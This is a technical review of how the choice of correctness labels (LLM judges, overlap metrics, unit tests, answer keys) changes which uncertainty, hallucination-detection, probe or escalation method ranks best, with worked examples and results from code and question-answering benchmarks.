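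The labels still come from a language-model judge. GPT-4 agreed with human checkers on 98% of 97 English claims and on 89% of the claims they checked in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Only about 16 of the English claims were false, so this was a small test of whether GPT-4 can find errors. In Russian, people marked 15.6% of 275 randomly chosen claims as false, but GPT-4 marked 58.6% of all claims as unsupported. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the checked claims were probably not representative.

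### Specific kinds of hallucination

Agnimo and colleagues replaced general correctness with four narrower targets. On RAGTruth, a response is bad if any passage lacks support in the supplied document, even if the passage is true. The other three come from HalluLens, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and use Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. They cover short answers, long answers, and questions about things that don't exist, where a good response rejects the premise.

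For long answers, the judge checks each claim against Wikipedia passages. If s of a response's m claims have support, its quality is the F1 score of

precision = s / m and recall = min(s / 32, 1)

Recall here measures how close a response comes to a quota of 32 supported claims. A short response with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 but an F1 of only 0.48. The study counts any F1 below 0.5 as an error when it calculates AUROC, so it would count this response as an error.

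The table gives AUROC averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. AttentionScore uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones.

| Method | Unsupported by the document | Wrong short answer | Low F1 on long answer | Accepts a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
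| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Degree matrix, contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The degree matrix is among the best methods for long answers but worse than chance for passages that the document doesn't support. AttentionScore shows the opposite pattern. Rankings of the methods on different tasks were almost unrelated when the model stayed the same, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13. Different models' rankings on the same task agreed better, with averages from 0.30 to 0.71.

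The questions and responses also differ between the tasks, so the low agreement can't be attributed to the targets alone. Agnimo and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which they kept the responses and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the labels. The table shows how well the rankings of about 45 methods agreed before and after each change.

| Change in the labels | Performance measure | Rank correlation |
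|---|---|---|
| Another judge, three HalluLens tasks | AUROC | 0.906 to 0.995 |
| Precision or recall, long answers | AUROC | 0.844 to 0.961 |
| Contradicted or merely unsupported passages, any amount | AUROC | 0.613 to 0.933 |
| Contradicted or merely unsupported passages, any amount | PRR | 0.679 to 0.921 |
| Contradicted or merely unsupported passages, share of the text | PRR | −0.561 to −0.123 |

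Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-72B changed the rankings only slightly, even when it changed many labels. The two judges gave the same right-or-wrong label to only 72% of Mistral's long answers. Precision and recall also produced similar rankings despite very different labels. For the larger Llama model, the two metrics had low agreement on which long answers were bad (kappa = 0.192).

However, high correlations across 45 methods don't guarantee that the same method comes first. Several poor methods stay near the bottom in most settings, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between the best methods.

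The last row shows most clearly that rankings can change with the quality being measured. RAGTruth's annotators marked passages that contradict the document and passages that merely lack support in it. Each target was the share of the text covered by one kind of passage. Methods that ranked high on one target tended to rank low on the other, and the two top-five lists had no methods in common. Both targets come from the same human annotations, so an unreliable automatic metric can't be the cause.

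Even this reversal depends on the performance measure. When Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods by how strongly their scores correlated with the same shares, the agreement was positive for all three models, ranging from 0.179 to 0.716. The difference may arise because PRR averages quality, so a few responses with large marked passages can dominate it.

### What a reversal means for a user

Two metrics can disagree because one makes errors or because they measure different qualities. A developer can tell which by asking people to rate a sample of outputs separately for each quality. If people's faithfulness ratings disagree with a faithfulness metric, the metric is making errors. If the faithfulness metric matches those ratings and a coverage metric matches separate ratings of coverage, the two metrics measure different qualities. A single overall rating can't separate the two causes,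 because each rater decides how much each quality counts.

When errors in the metric cause the reversal, the developer should disregard that metric's ranking, whatever the application. A method that looks good only because it shares the metric's errors will let bad outputs through to users.

When the metrics measure different qualities, the right method depends on the application. A tool that summarises medical records may need the method that best detects unsupported statements, even if some summaries leave things out. A tool that searches the same records for every mention of an allergy needs the one that best detects omissions. The developer also has to measure selective risk for the quality that matters, because a low rate of unsupported statements doesn't mean few summaries are incomplete. If both failures are serious, the system can use two uncertainty scores and withhold an output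 when either is too high, but it will answer less often.

The benchmark has no separate human ratings of adequacy and fluency for the translation results. A developer who cares mainly about meaning has some reason to try the entailment methods that rank highest under AlignScore, but should first test them on translations that people have checked for meaning.

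## Do unit tests and other exact checks remove the problem?

Exact checks remove the errors that come from comparing an answer with a reference text, but they don't determine which uncertainty method is best. A test suite can pass a wrong program, so switching to a stricter suite can reverse the ranking of methods. Even with reliable labels, the best method differs between tasks, so the best one for code may not be the best for open questions.

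An exact check, such as a unit test or a multiple-choice answer key, needs no cutoff on a similarity score, and its result doesn't depend on a judge's prompt or random sampling. The result also doesn't depend on wording, so two sorting programs with almost no text in common can pass the same tests.

Researchers who use unit tests still have to choose how to score a program that passes only some of them. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted a program as right only if it passed every test. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, used that rule in one experiment and the share of tests passed in another. A program that passes nine of ten tests is wrong under the first rule and 90% right under the second.

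The answer key can also be faulty. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what the kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of. The reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently "wild cat" with a letter missing, so exact matching would always reject the right answer.

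### A wrong program that passes three tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and it produces this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function passes three tests, correctly returning false for 2023 and true for 2024 and 2000. It fails a fourth because it returns true for 1900. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

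The function is short and looks familiar, so a model could easily assign it high confidence. In this example, the function is L, and there are five programs for other tasks, of which P and Q are right and X, Y and Z are wrong. From most to least certain, method 1 ranks the six programs L P Q X Y Z, and method 2 ranks them P Q X L Y Z. The last two columns show the selective risk if the system releases only the two most certain programs.

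| Tests for the leap-year task | AUROC, method 1 | AUROC, method 2 | Risk, method 1 | Risk, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 |

With three tests, method 1 gets credit for assigning L high confidence, and method 2 loses a pair for assigning it lower confidence. Adding the fourth test reverses their ranking. A developer who had only the first three tests would choose method 1 and release the faulty function.

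If the tests are correct, a correct program always passes them, so the only labelling errors are incorrect programs that pass. These errors could well depend on the uncertainty score, because a program that fails only on a rare input probably resembles a correct program more than one that fails immediately. Weak tests would then favour methods that assign high confidence to almost correct programs.

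### Original and extended test suites

HumanEval and MBPP are two widely used sets of short Python tasks. The EvalPlus project added stronger tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It would be easy to measure how the stronger tests affect a ranking of uncertainty methods. A study could score a set of programs once with every method, label the programs with the original tests and then with the extended ones, and compare the two rankings.

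Recent studies of code generation use one version or the other. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the original HumanEval and MBPP tests. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use the extended ones. The two studies also test different models and mostly different methods, so comparing them can't show how much the ranking of methods changes under stricter tests.

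Changing even a few labels could have a large effect because the benchmarks are small. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so by Amit and colleagues' worst-case estimate, five changed labels could shift an AUROC by about 0.06 when roughly half the programs are correct.

### Judges and overlap metrics against exact labels

Researchers can also use exact checks to test other quality metrics. Ielanskyi and colleagues took outputs they could check exactly, labelled them again with overlap metrics and judges, and compared the resulting rankings of the uncertainty methods. They used BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks with unit tests, and COLLIE, in which a model writes text that has to meet stated constraints that a program can verify.

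Of the approximate metrics, only the largest judges came close to reproducing the exact ranking on COLLIE, and only with a modified prompt. Reproducing it is hard because many unrelated texts can meet the same constraints. Suppose the task is to write an eight-word sentence that ends in "river", and the reference is "The children walked slowly down towards the river". The answer "My uncle lost his hat in the river" is also correct, but its ROUGE-L F1 is only 0.25.

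The usual judge prompt has the same flaw. The judge is given an "expected answer" and must decide whether the proposed answer means the same thing, and the sentence about the uncle does not. The modified prompt describes the references as example answers, and the judge must decide whether the proposed answer is correct. The judge then has a reason to accept the sentence but still has to count the words, which may be why larger judges did better.

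The judge's sampling temperature had little effect, but the prompt mattered a lot, especially on COLLIE. A prompt that works for trivia questions can therefore give misleading rankings on a task with many right answers. Coding is also such a task, since a correct program may use a different algorithm from the reference program.

### Tests that need no quality metric

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tried two experiments that don't label answers. The first is *out-of-distribution detection*, which tests whether a method gives higher uncertainty scores to inputs unlike those the model can handle. They used Known-Unknowns, a collection of questions without settled answers, and the 5,945 questions in SQuAD 2.0 that can't be answered from the accompanying passage. Each question is labeled as unanswerable or ordinary, and a good method should give the unanswerable ones higher scores.

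The second experiment is *perturbation detection*. The researchers shuffled some of the words in the passages from CoQA and SQuAD 2.0 and tested whether uncertainty rose with the share of words they had moved. For a question xᵢ, a shuffling strength s and an uncertainty score u, the measure is

average over questions i of correlation[ u(xᵢ shuffled with strength s), s ]

The results differed from those on every other task. Dividing by length helped both perplexity and semantic entropy, and answer length alone was a very strong signal. Elsewhere, Ielanskyi and colleagues go too far in describing length normalisation as harmful in practically every setting, since length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three most often in their own question-answering tests.

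Neither experiment directly tests whether a method can detect wrong answers. A model may still find the right name in a shuffled passage, in which case the method should assign high confidence. A model may also correctly reply, with high confidence, that a question has no answer. Withholding that reply would gain nothing, but the out-of-distribution test gives a method a better score for assigning it low confidence. These experiments avoid labelling errors by measuring something else, so they can support a comparison of methods for selective prediction but can't replace it.

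### Which methods lead on code

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 uncertainty scores on programs from four open code models with seven or eight billion parameters. Although all the labels came from running the extended tests, the best method changed from one model and benchmark to another:

| Model | Best on HumanEval+ | AUROC | Best on MBPP+ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Perplexity | 0.670 | Ensemble score | 0.598 |
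| DeepSeek-Coder | Graph eigenvalues | 0.632 | Ensemble score | 0.696 |
| OpenCoder | Rényi divergence | 0.640 | Ensemble score | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Conditional PMI | 0.681 | Token entropy (tied) | 0.629 |

The ensemble score combines the probabilities of several sampled programs, and Rényi divergence measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. Conditional PMI has the highest score for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ but scores only 0.503 to 0.589 for the other three models on the same benchmark.

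Chance explains part of this variety. With 117 passing and 47 failing programs, an AUROC of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of 17 scores is probably somewhat inflated by chance. The finding that no method reaches 0.70 anywhere is more reliable.

Rathnasuriya and Yang report identical AUROCs for sequence probability and perplexity in all eight cases. The two would normally differ, so the researchers probably divided both by length. Their study therefore seems to leave out plain sequence probability. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that plain sequence probability and EigenScore both work well on code. In question answering, EigenScore benefited from ROUGE-L's bias against long answers. Unit tests have no such bias, so EigenScore's good result on code must have another cause. Longer programs may fail more often because they have more places for a mistake.

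Methods that run the programs have done better. *Code Is More Than Text* combines three scores: the average entropy of the five least certain tokens, the agreement between several plans that the model writes in plain language, and the share of the model's own test cases that the program passes. Averaged over five models, the combined score has an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method developed for ordinary text.

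The best single score still depends on the benchmark. For Qwen3-14B, token entropy reaches 0.813 on introductory programming problems but only 0.570 on MBPP, where the model's own tests reach 0.730. The entropy of tokens in code comments is worse than chance, at 0.375, so averaging over the whole output mixes a useful signal with a misleading one.

Wei and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to code by running the sampled programs on generated inputs and grouping those that return the same outputs. This method detects disagreement between programs, so it misses a mistake that the model repeats. Qwen3-8B wrote six programs for each of a set of easy contest problems. In 49% of the cases where at least three of the six were wrong, five or more shared the same wrong behaviour.

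Their solution is to draw half the programs from a second model. The entropy of the mixture has two parts:

ensemble entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between the models

If one model always makes one mistake and the other always makes a different one, the entropy within each model is 0, but the ensemble entropy is log 2, or 0.69. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and the share of hidden tests passed from −0.67 to −0.74. Entropy computed from token probabilities did far worse, with a correlation of +0.27 for Qwen3-14B, meaning that higher uncertainty went with better programs.

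Even with exact labels, a study's results can mislead if a method computes its confidence score with the same check that provides the labels. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) report that P(True) is by far the best of five methods on HumanEval for two of their three models, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78. But instead of asking the model to judge its answer, their version of P(True) samples several programs and computes the share that pass the benchmark's tests, which also provide the labels. A deployed system couldn't compute this score without the tests, and if it had them, it could directly test the program it was about to release.

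*Code Is More Than Text* avoids this circularity by keeping the model's own tests separate from the official ones. The ranking of the other four methods that Rakasi and colleagues tested changes with the model. Averaging token entropy over differently worded prompts gives the strongest correlation for Llama, −0.63, but almost none for DeepSeek, where a probe trained to predict semantic entropy does best.

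### When the most certain programs are the worst

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested selective prediction itself. They ranked the programs by average token confidence, kept the most certain ones and measured how many of those passed:

| Model and benchmark | Pass rate, all programs | Share kept | Pass rate, kept programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 10% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 65.9% | 25% | 80.0% |
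| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 71.2% | 25% | 67.4% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 10% | 0% |

The small drop for OpenCoder amounts to about four of 95 programs, so it could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the BigCodeBench results, where a random quarter of CodeLlama's programs would contain about 19 that pass, but the most certain quarter contains none. A developer who used this score to decide which programs to release would do worse than by choosing at random.

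On BigCodeBench, both models were more confident on average in their failing programs than in their passing ones. Confidence also varied much more among the failing programs. This may be because some failed outputs were very predictable text, such as repeated lines or code copied from the prompt. Unit tests fail both these outputs and programs with subtle bugs, so the labels alone can't show which kind of failure received high confidence.

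Wei and colleagues found better results on LiveCodeBench. They allowed the system to accept at most 5% or 10% of the failing programs and measured the share of passing programs that it accepted:

| Main model | One model, 5% limit | Two models, 5% limit | One model, 10% limit | Two models, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
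| gpt-oss-20B | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B, the single-model share almost exactly doubles when the limit doubles. This suggests that many problems tie at zero entropy because all their sampled programs behave alike. No threshold can separate tied problems, so the researchers probably estimated these values by drawing a straight line between the possible thresholds. Adding the second model has a real advantage because it breaks many of the ties.

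Their abstract reports an accuracy gain of 53.4%. This appears to be a relative increase, close to the rise from 0.41 to 0.63 in the share of correct accept-or-reject decisions for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The 0.63 can't belong to the same threshold as the table above, because a system that accepts 77% of the passing programs and rejects at least 90% of the failing ones must be right at least 77% of the time. The ties may explain this mismatch too.

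The comparison also changes the programs being tested, not only the uncertainty method, because with two models the system chooses its final program from a mixed set. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers that are easier to judge. A cleaner comparison would apply both scores to the same fixed set of programs.

### Multiple-choice options as answers

Liu and colleagues found a way to use exact labels to evaluate confidence methods meant for free text. Their framework, MCQA-Eval, removes the options from a multiple-choice prompt so that it looks like an open question. It then inserts each option as if the model had written it and computes the confidence score. The answer key provides the label, which removes the cutoff and the label noise that they had found could change rankings.

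One QASC question, for example, asks what climate is generally described in terms of. A probability method uses the probability the model assigns to each option, such as "sand" or "local weather conditions", after the question. A sampling method draws several answers from the model, adds one option to the set and measures how similar that option is to the sampled answers. The samples need no labels because they are used only for comparison.

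Liu and colleagues compared MCQA-Eval's rankings with their QASC rankings from GPT-4o-mini's labels. By a count of the published ranks, the two differ on 1 of the 30 pairs of methods at a cutoff of 0.9, 11 at 0.7 and 8 at 0.5. They present the match at 0.9 as evidence that the framework is consistent with existing evaluations. A cutoff of 0.7 would have suggested a disagreement, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which cutoff gives the most reliable ranking.

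The framework takes much less time than a judge, which needed about two and a half hours to label 18,520 answers. Across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the ranking on a set of commonsense questions was mostly stable, except for P(True), which did very well for every model but the oldest, Llama 2.

The main weakness is that the options aren't the model's own answers. Suppose a question has eight options, and the model gives one of the wrong ones the highest confidence and the right one the second highest. If the model answered freely, it would probably give the wrong answer with confidence, which is the kind of error that is most important to catch in selective prediction. In MCQA-Eval, the right option ranks above six of the seven wrong ones, so the method gets 86% of the pairs within this question correct. Obviously wrong options such as "sand" can make a method look good even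 if it can't detect the mistakes that the model would make.

Liu and colleagues recommend using the framework alongside existing tests. They warn that trained probes may do worse on inserted options than on a model's own text. The framework also requires a separate score for each answer, but ordinary semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so it can't rank the options.

### Long answers with only one correct text

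Amit and colleagues built SALT, a benchmark that provides exact labels for long answers without replacing the model's own output. A program generates each problem with its complete solution, and each problem has only one acceptable answer. The main results cover six tasks, from mathematics and logic to code and translation.

In matrix multiplication, for example, the answer is a long table of numbers. Each number is one unit and is right only if it matches the solution exactly. If the correct entry is 135, 13 and −135 are both wrong, although an overlap metric might give them partial credit. Labeling the numbers requires no judge, and researchers can generate problems that no model has seen in training.

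SALT measures AUROC in two ways. The pooled version compares units from all the answers, and the within-answer version compares only units from the same answer. A method can do well on the pooled version just by giving higher confidence to easy problems than to hard ones, but it has to do well on the within-answer version to flag the one wrong number in a table.

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence scores often failed to separate right from wrong for single units, even when they worked better for whole lines. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at ranking the units. Because the labels are exact, judge errors can't explain either result.

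This precision comes from tasks whose answers can't be paraphrased, so semantic entropy can offer little benefit on a table of numbers. Amit and colleagues focus on stated confidence and scores computed from token probabilities, so their results provide little evidence about how sampling methods would rank.

### Can checkable tasks stand in for open ones?

In *Position*, Chen and colleagues argue that evaluation should rest on objective truth. They claim that most uncertainty methods are a form of clustering. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers, graph methods measure how far the samples split into groups, and P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region where the model is confident. All of these measure how consistent a model is with itself, so none can detect an error that the model makes consistently. Wei and colleagues found such errors in Qwen3-8B's programs, which repeated the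 same mistakes.

The second part of the argument is that correctness labels for open questions are unreliable. Researchers need these labels because they can't observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so they test whether its uncertainty predicts correctness instead. For open questions, they are therefore testing one doubtful measurement with another. Chen and colleagues call for tests that concentrate on confident errors, models trained to express uncertainty, and fact-by-fact checks of answers in place of judges.

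They also show that the methods agree little on which questions are most uncertain. On QASC, they took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number that both methods in a pair selected by the number that at least one selected. The result was 0.13 for semantic entropy and graph eigenvalues, and 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True). Two random selections would give about 0.05. With so little overlap, a single labelling error is likely to affect the methods differently.

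Selective prediction only needs to rank right answers above wrong ones, not measure a model's true uncertainty, so correctness is the appropriate thing to test. But checking fact by fact doesn't guarantee objective labels. Amit and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks of this kind use models to split the text into facts and verify them, and that both steps add errors.

A more serious objection is that checkable tasks may not represent open-ended ones. Ielanskyi and colleagues find that the strongest uncertainty methods differ between code, constrained text and question answering. Switching from trivia questions with a judge to programs with unit tests removes the judge's errors, but it also changes the task, the length of the outputs and the kinds of mistake. If the ranking of methods changes, the researcher can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

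For a coding assistant, unit tests are the right labels if they are thorough. For a system that answers medical questions, a ranking from code or matrix multiplication is weak evidence. Exact checks are still useful there for part of the task. Researchers could select medical questions whose answers are numbers or codes from a fixed list, check those answers exactly, and label them again with the usual judge. Any change in the ranking would then come from the judge, although the judge could make errors on longer explanations that these short answers don't reveal.

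## Does the metric also change which trained detector or escalation rule looks best?

The metric can also change which trained detector or escalation rule looks best, but there is much less evidence for this than for uncertainty methods, where several groups have re-ranked whole sets of methods under different metrics. For trained detectors, Santilli and colleagues compared two probes trained on different labels, but their discussion doesn't distinguish between them. For escalation, the main example is *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), in which correcting 28 of 240 labels reversed which of two judge models had the better probabilities.

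Labels matter more here because a probe learns its weights from them and an escalation rule usually gets its threshold from them.

### How a probe learns the metric's errors

A probe learns to predict the labels in its training data, whether or not they are correct. Let z be the hidden state that the probe reads and r(z) the true chance that an answer with this hidden state is right. The metric accepts a share s(z) of the right answers and rejects a share t(z) of the wrong ones. With enough data, a flexible probe's output approaches

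P(label "right" | z) = s(z) × r(z) + (1 − t(z)) × (1 − r(z))

If s and t are the same for every hidden state and add up to more than 1, this probability rises with r(z). The probe then ranks answers as it would after training on perfect labels. But if the metric accepts some kinds of right answer less often than others, the probe can learn that pattern too.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 long answers, of which 900 are right, and 1,000 short ones, of which 600 are right. ROUGE-L accepts 30% of the right long answers, 95% of the right short ones and 5% of the wrong answers of either length, so it accepts 275 long answers and 590 short ones. A probe that can detect only length would rate short answers as safer if trained on these labels, but long answers as safer if trained on perfect labels. The table counts ties as half.

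| Training labels | AUROC under true labels | AUROC under ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Each probe ranks first under the metric that produced its training labels. The effect should usually be smaller with real hidden states, which contain much more than length. More training data wouldn't remove it, because the probe would only learn the metric's systematic errors more precisely.

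This creates another possible source of bias, besides features such as length that affect both the uncertainty score and the metric. Any pattern in the errors that is detectable from the hidden states can become a shared bias, even if it wouldn't affect an untrained method.

Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L recall labels with a cutoff of 0.5 and another on labels from their Qwen2.5-72B judge. They report that the probes' performance relative to other methods "varies dramatically" with the metric, but they don't discuss whether each probe did best when evaluated with the kind of label it was trained on. The result is consistent with probes learning the metric's errors, but it doesn't show that this is the cause.

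The comparison between the two probes was also uneven. The same judge labelled one probe's training and test answers. No test used the recall probe's exact training rule, because the recall test required every word of the reference. If the reference is "11 November 1918", the answer "11 November 1919" has a recall of 0.67, so it counts as right in training and wrong in the recall test.

### Different judges for training and test labels

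One safeguard is to use different judges for the training and test labels. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* does this for an encoder trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact. Llama-3.1-8B answered each training question ten times, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled the answers as right or wrong. Each training example combined two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question, and training moved the vectors of the right answers together and the wrong one away. The test labels came from Llama-3.1-70B. On these labels, grouping answers with the encoder instead of the usual natural language inference model raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726.

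If one judge had supplied both the training and test labels, its errors could have influenced what the encoder learned and then made its test results look better. For example, if the judge often marked long correct answers wrong, the encoder would learn to separate them from short answers with the same meaning. In testing, a question that produced both long and short answers would get a high uncertainty score. The judge would also be more likely to mark a long answer to that question wrong, so the encoder would seem to have detected a real error.

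Using separate judges keeps a detector from getting credit for matching one judge's quirks, but it can still get credit for matching errors that both judges share. Two language models can make the same mistakes, especially when both follow the same instructions, so the paper's claim that separate judges remove any dependency between the two sets of labels "by construction" is too strong. The study has no comparison with a single judge, so it doesn't measure how much using separate judges changed the results.

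The researchers also tried labelling each question by the majority verdict on all 20 sampled answers, instead of the verdict on the greedy answer alone. Their encoder still improved every kind of method on average. This shows the result doesn't depend on which answers they judged, but the test can't detect a bias in the judge itself.

Using the same judge for training and test labels may have only a small effect, since the detectors in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* lost little AUROC when a different judge supplied the test labels. A detector trained on ROUGE labels could lose more when tested on a judge's labels, because ROUGE labels differ from a judge's more than two judges' labels differ from each other.

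### Entropy combined with a trained probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* combines an entropy score with a probe trained to predict correctness. The probe reads the model's hidden state just before the answer begins. It therefore can't see the answer's length, although the question may hint at it. A second logistic regression combines the two signals:

risk = sigmoid( w₀ + w₁ × entropy score + w₂ × (1 − probe's probability of correctness) )

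The combination is meant to catch confident errors. For many questions, Qwen3-4B gave answers with the same meaning in every sample, so the semantic entropy was 0 whether the answer was right or wrong. The probe's scores for these answers varied, so it could help separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
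|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combined score is best for Qwen and Gemma, while semantic entropy alone is best for Llama and Ministral. Adding the probe raised semantic entropy's AUROC in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, so for semantic entropy the detailed results don't support the paper's claim of consistent gains on all three datasets. The probe helped the average token log-probability, a weaker method, in 10 of the 12.

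The study labelled its training, calibration and test answers with one judging procedure and didn't test this ranking under a second label source. Semantic entropy uses no correctness labels, but the probe and the combined score were both trained on labels from the same judge that later graded them. Some of the combined score's 0.066 lead for Qwen could therefore come from learning the judge's errors. Each test set also has only 150 questions, which leaves a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03 on the Qwen scores.

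The researchers also used the judge's labels to set the threshold for answering. They chose the loosest threshold that kept the measured risk on the calibration answers within a target. Suppose the system releases 1,000 answers and 80 are wrong. If the judge marks only 40 of these as wrong, and also marks 10 right answers as wrong, the measured risk is 5%, although the true risk is 8%. Testing the system with the same judge would hide the problem, because the judge would probably make similar errors on the test answers.

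### Escalation as selective prediction with a price

Escalating an uncertain case to a person or a stronger model costs money or time, and the second decision can also be wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the chances that the first and second decisions are wrong, w the cost of an error and c the cost of a hand-over. Accepting the first decision costs e₁ × w on average, and escalating costs c + e₂ × w. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

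e₁ − e₂ > c / w

If a hand-over costs $1 and an error costs $20, escalating is worthwhile only when the second model's decision is at least 5 percentage points less likely to be wrong than the first's. High uncertainty alone doesn't justify escalating, because some cases are equally hard for both models. A faulty quality metric can distort the estimates of the two models' error probabilities, e₁ and e₂, and so change which cases seem worth escalating.

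Li and colleagues studied escalation between two models that judge other models' answers. The first, JEV, is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, without writing any text. If JEV's highest probability was below a threshold, the second judge, GPT-6 Astra, made the decision instead. JEV cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6 Astra.

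With a threshold of 0.9, the system escalated 31.5% of 1,610 pairs of answers. It chose the better answer, according to the benchmark labels, 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Using a separate labelled sample, the researchers had chosen the lowest threshold at which the system's accuracy was no more than two points below GPT-6's. Their rule didn't set a penalty for errors.

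### Twenty-eight corrected labels

Li and colleagues also tested how much their comparison depended on the labels. They used 240 answers from HaluEval, a dataset that labels each answer as supported by the supplied evidence or as hallucinated. People rechecked every answer for which JEV or GPT-6 disagreed with the label, plus six controls. The researchers then replaced 28 labels and recalculated the scores without rerunning either model.

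| Measure | JEV, original labels | GPT-6, original labels | JEV, corrected labels | GPT-6, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.245 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| Log loss | 0.413 | 0.524 | 0.108 | 0.070 |
| Calibration error | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

JEV is better on all four measures with the original labels, but GPT-6 is better on all four with the corrected ones. Lower is better for the last three measures. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the label, and log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label.

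In 24 of the 28 cases, both models had disagreed with the faulty label, so correcting it raised their accuracy equally. The published counts imply that the other four corrections each turned a win for JEV into a win for GPT-6, which reversed the models' order on accuracy.

The 24 shared corrections still affected the probability measures, because a faulty label penalises a confident model more. If the label is wrong, a model that gives the right verdict a probability of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 1.96 for that answer, while a model that gives it 0.70 gets 0.98. On the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 96% of its verdicts, compared with 83% for JEV, so the faulty labels probably penalised GPT-6 more.

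The corrections aren't independent ground truth. A member of the research team checked all the answers without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. The plan called for a second human annotator, but the researchers used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author who had already seen the overall results settled the three HaluEval cases where the two disagreed. The check also missed most of the faulty labels that both models matched, because it included few controls.

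After the corrections, ten JEV errors and four GPT-6 errors remain. The human verdicts matched GPT-6's on eight of the ten answers where the models disagreed, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The correction is therefore better evidence that the comparison depends on the labels than that GPT-6 is the better judge on this dataset.

The reversal also doesn't show which model's confidence is better for deciding what to escalate. With the original labels, the two models had nearly the same AUROC on all 3,000 answers, 0.827 for JEV and 0.831 for GPT-6. So few errors remain after the corrections that a new AUROC would be too noisy to tell the models apart.

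### Would a different rule have won?

The same corrections would change how much the two-point rule escalates. With the original labels on the 240 answers, JEV alone is 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-6, so the rule would never escalate. With the corrected labels, JEV is 2.5 points less accurate, so the rule would require some escalation. Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 was then enough to match GPT-6's accuracy while escalating 11% of the answers.

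They also rechecked disputed labels on two other benchmarks. RewardBench mostly tests general preferences between answers, and JudgeBench tests harder questions of correctness. The table gives JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Original labels | Human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 400 pairs | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | −14.6 | −16.0 |
| HaluEval, 240 answers | +0.8 | −2.5 |

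On RewardBench, too, the human verdicts move JEV from inside the two-point tolerance to outside it. On JudgeBench, the gap is so large that the rule would require escalation either way. Label errors affect this rule only when the models disagree, because when they agree, the final verdict is the same whichever model decides.

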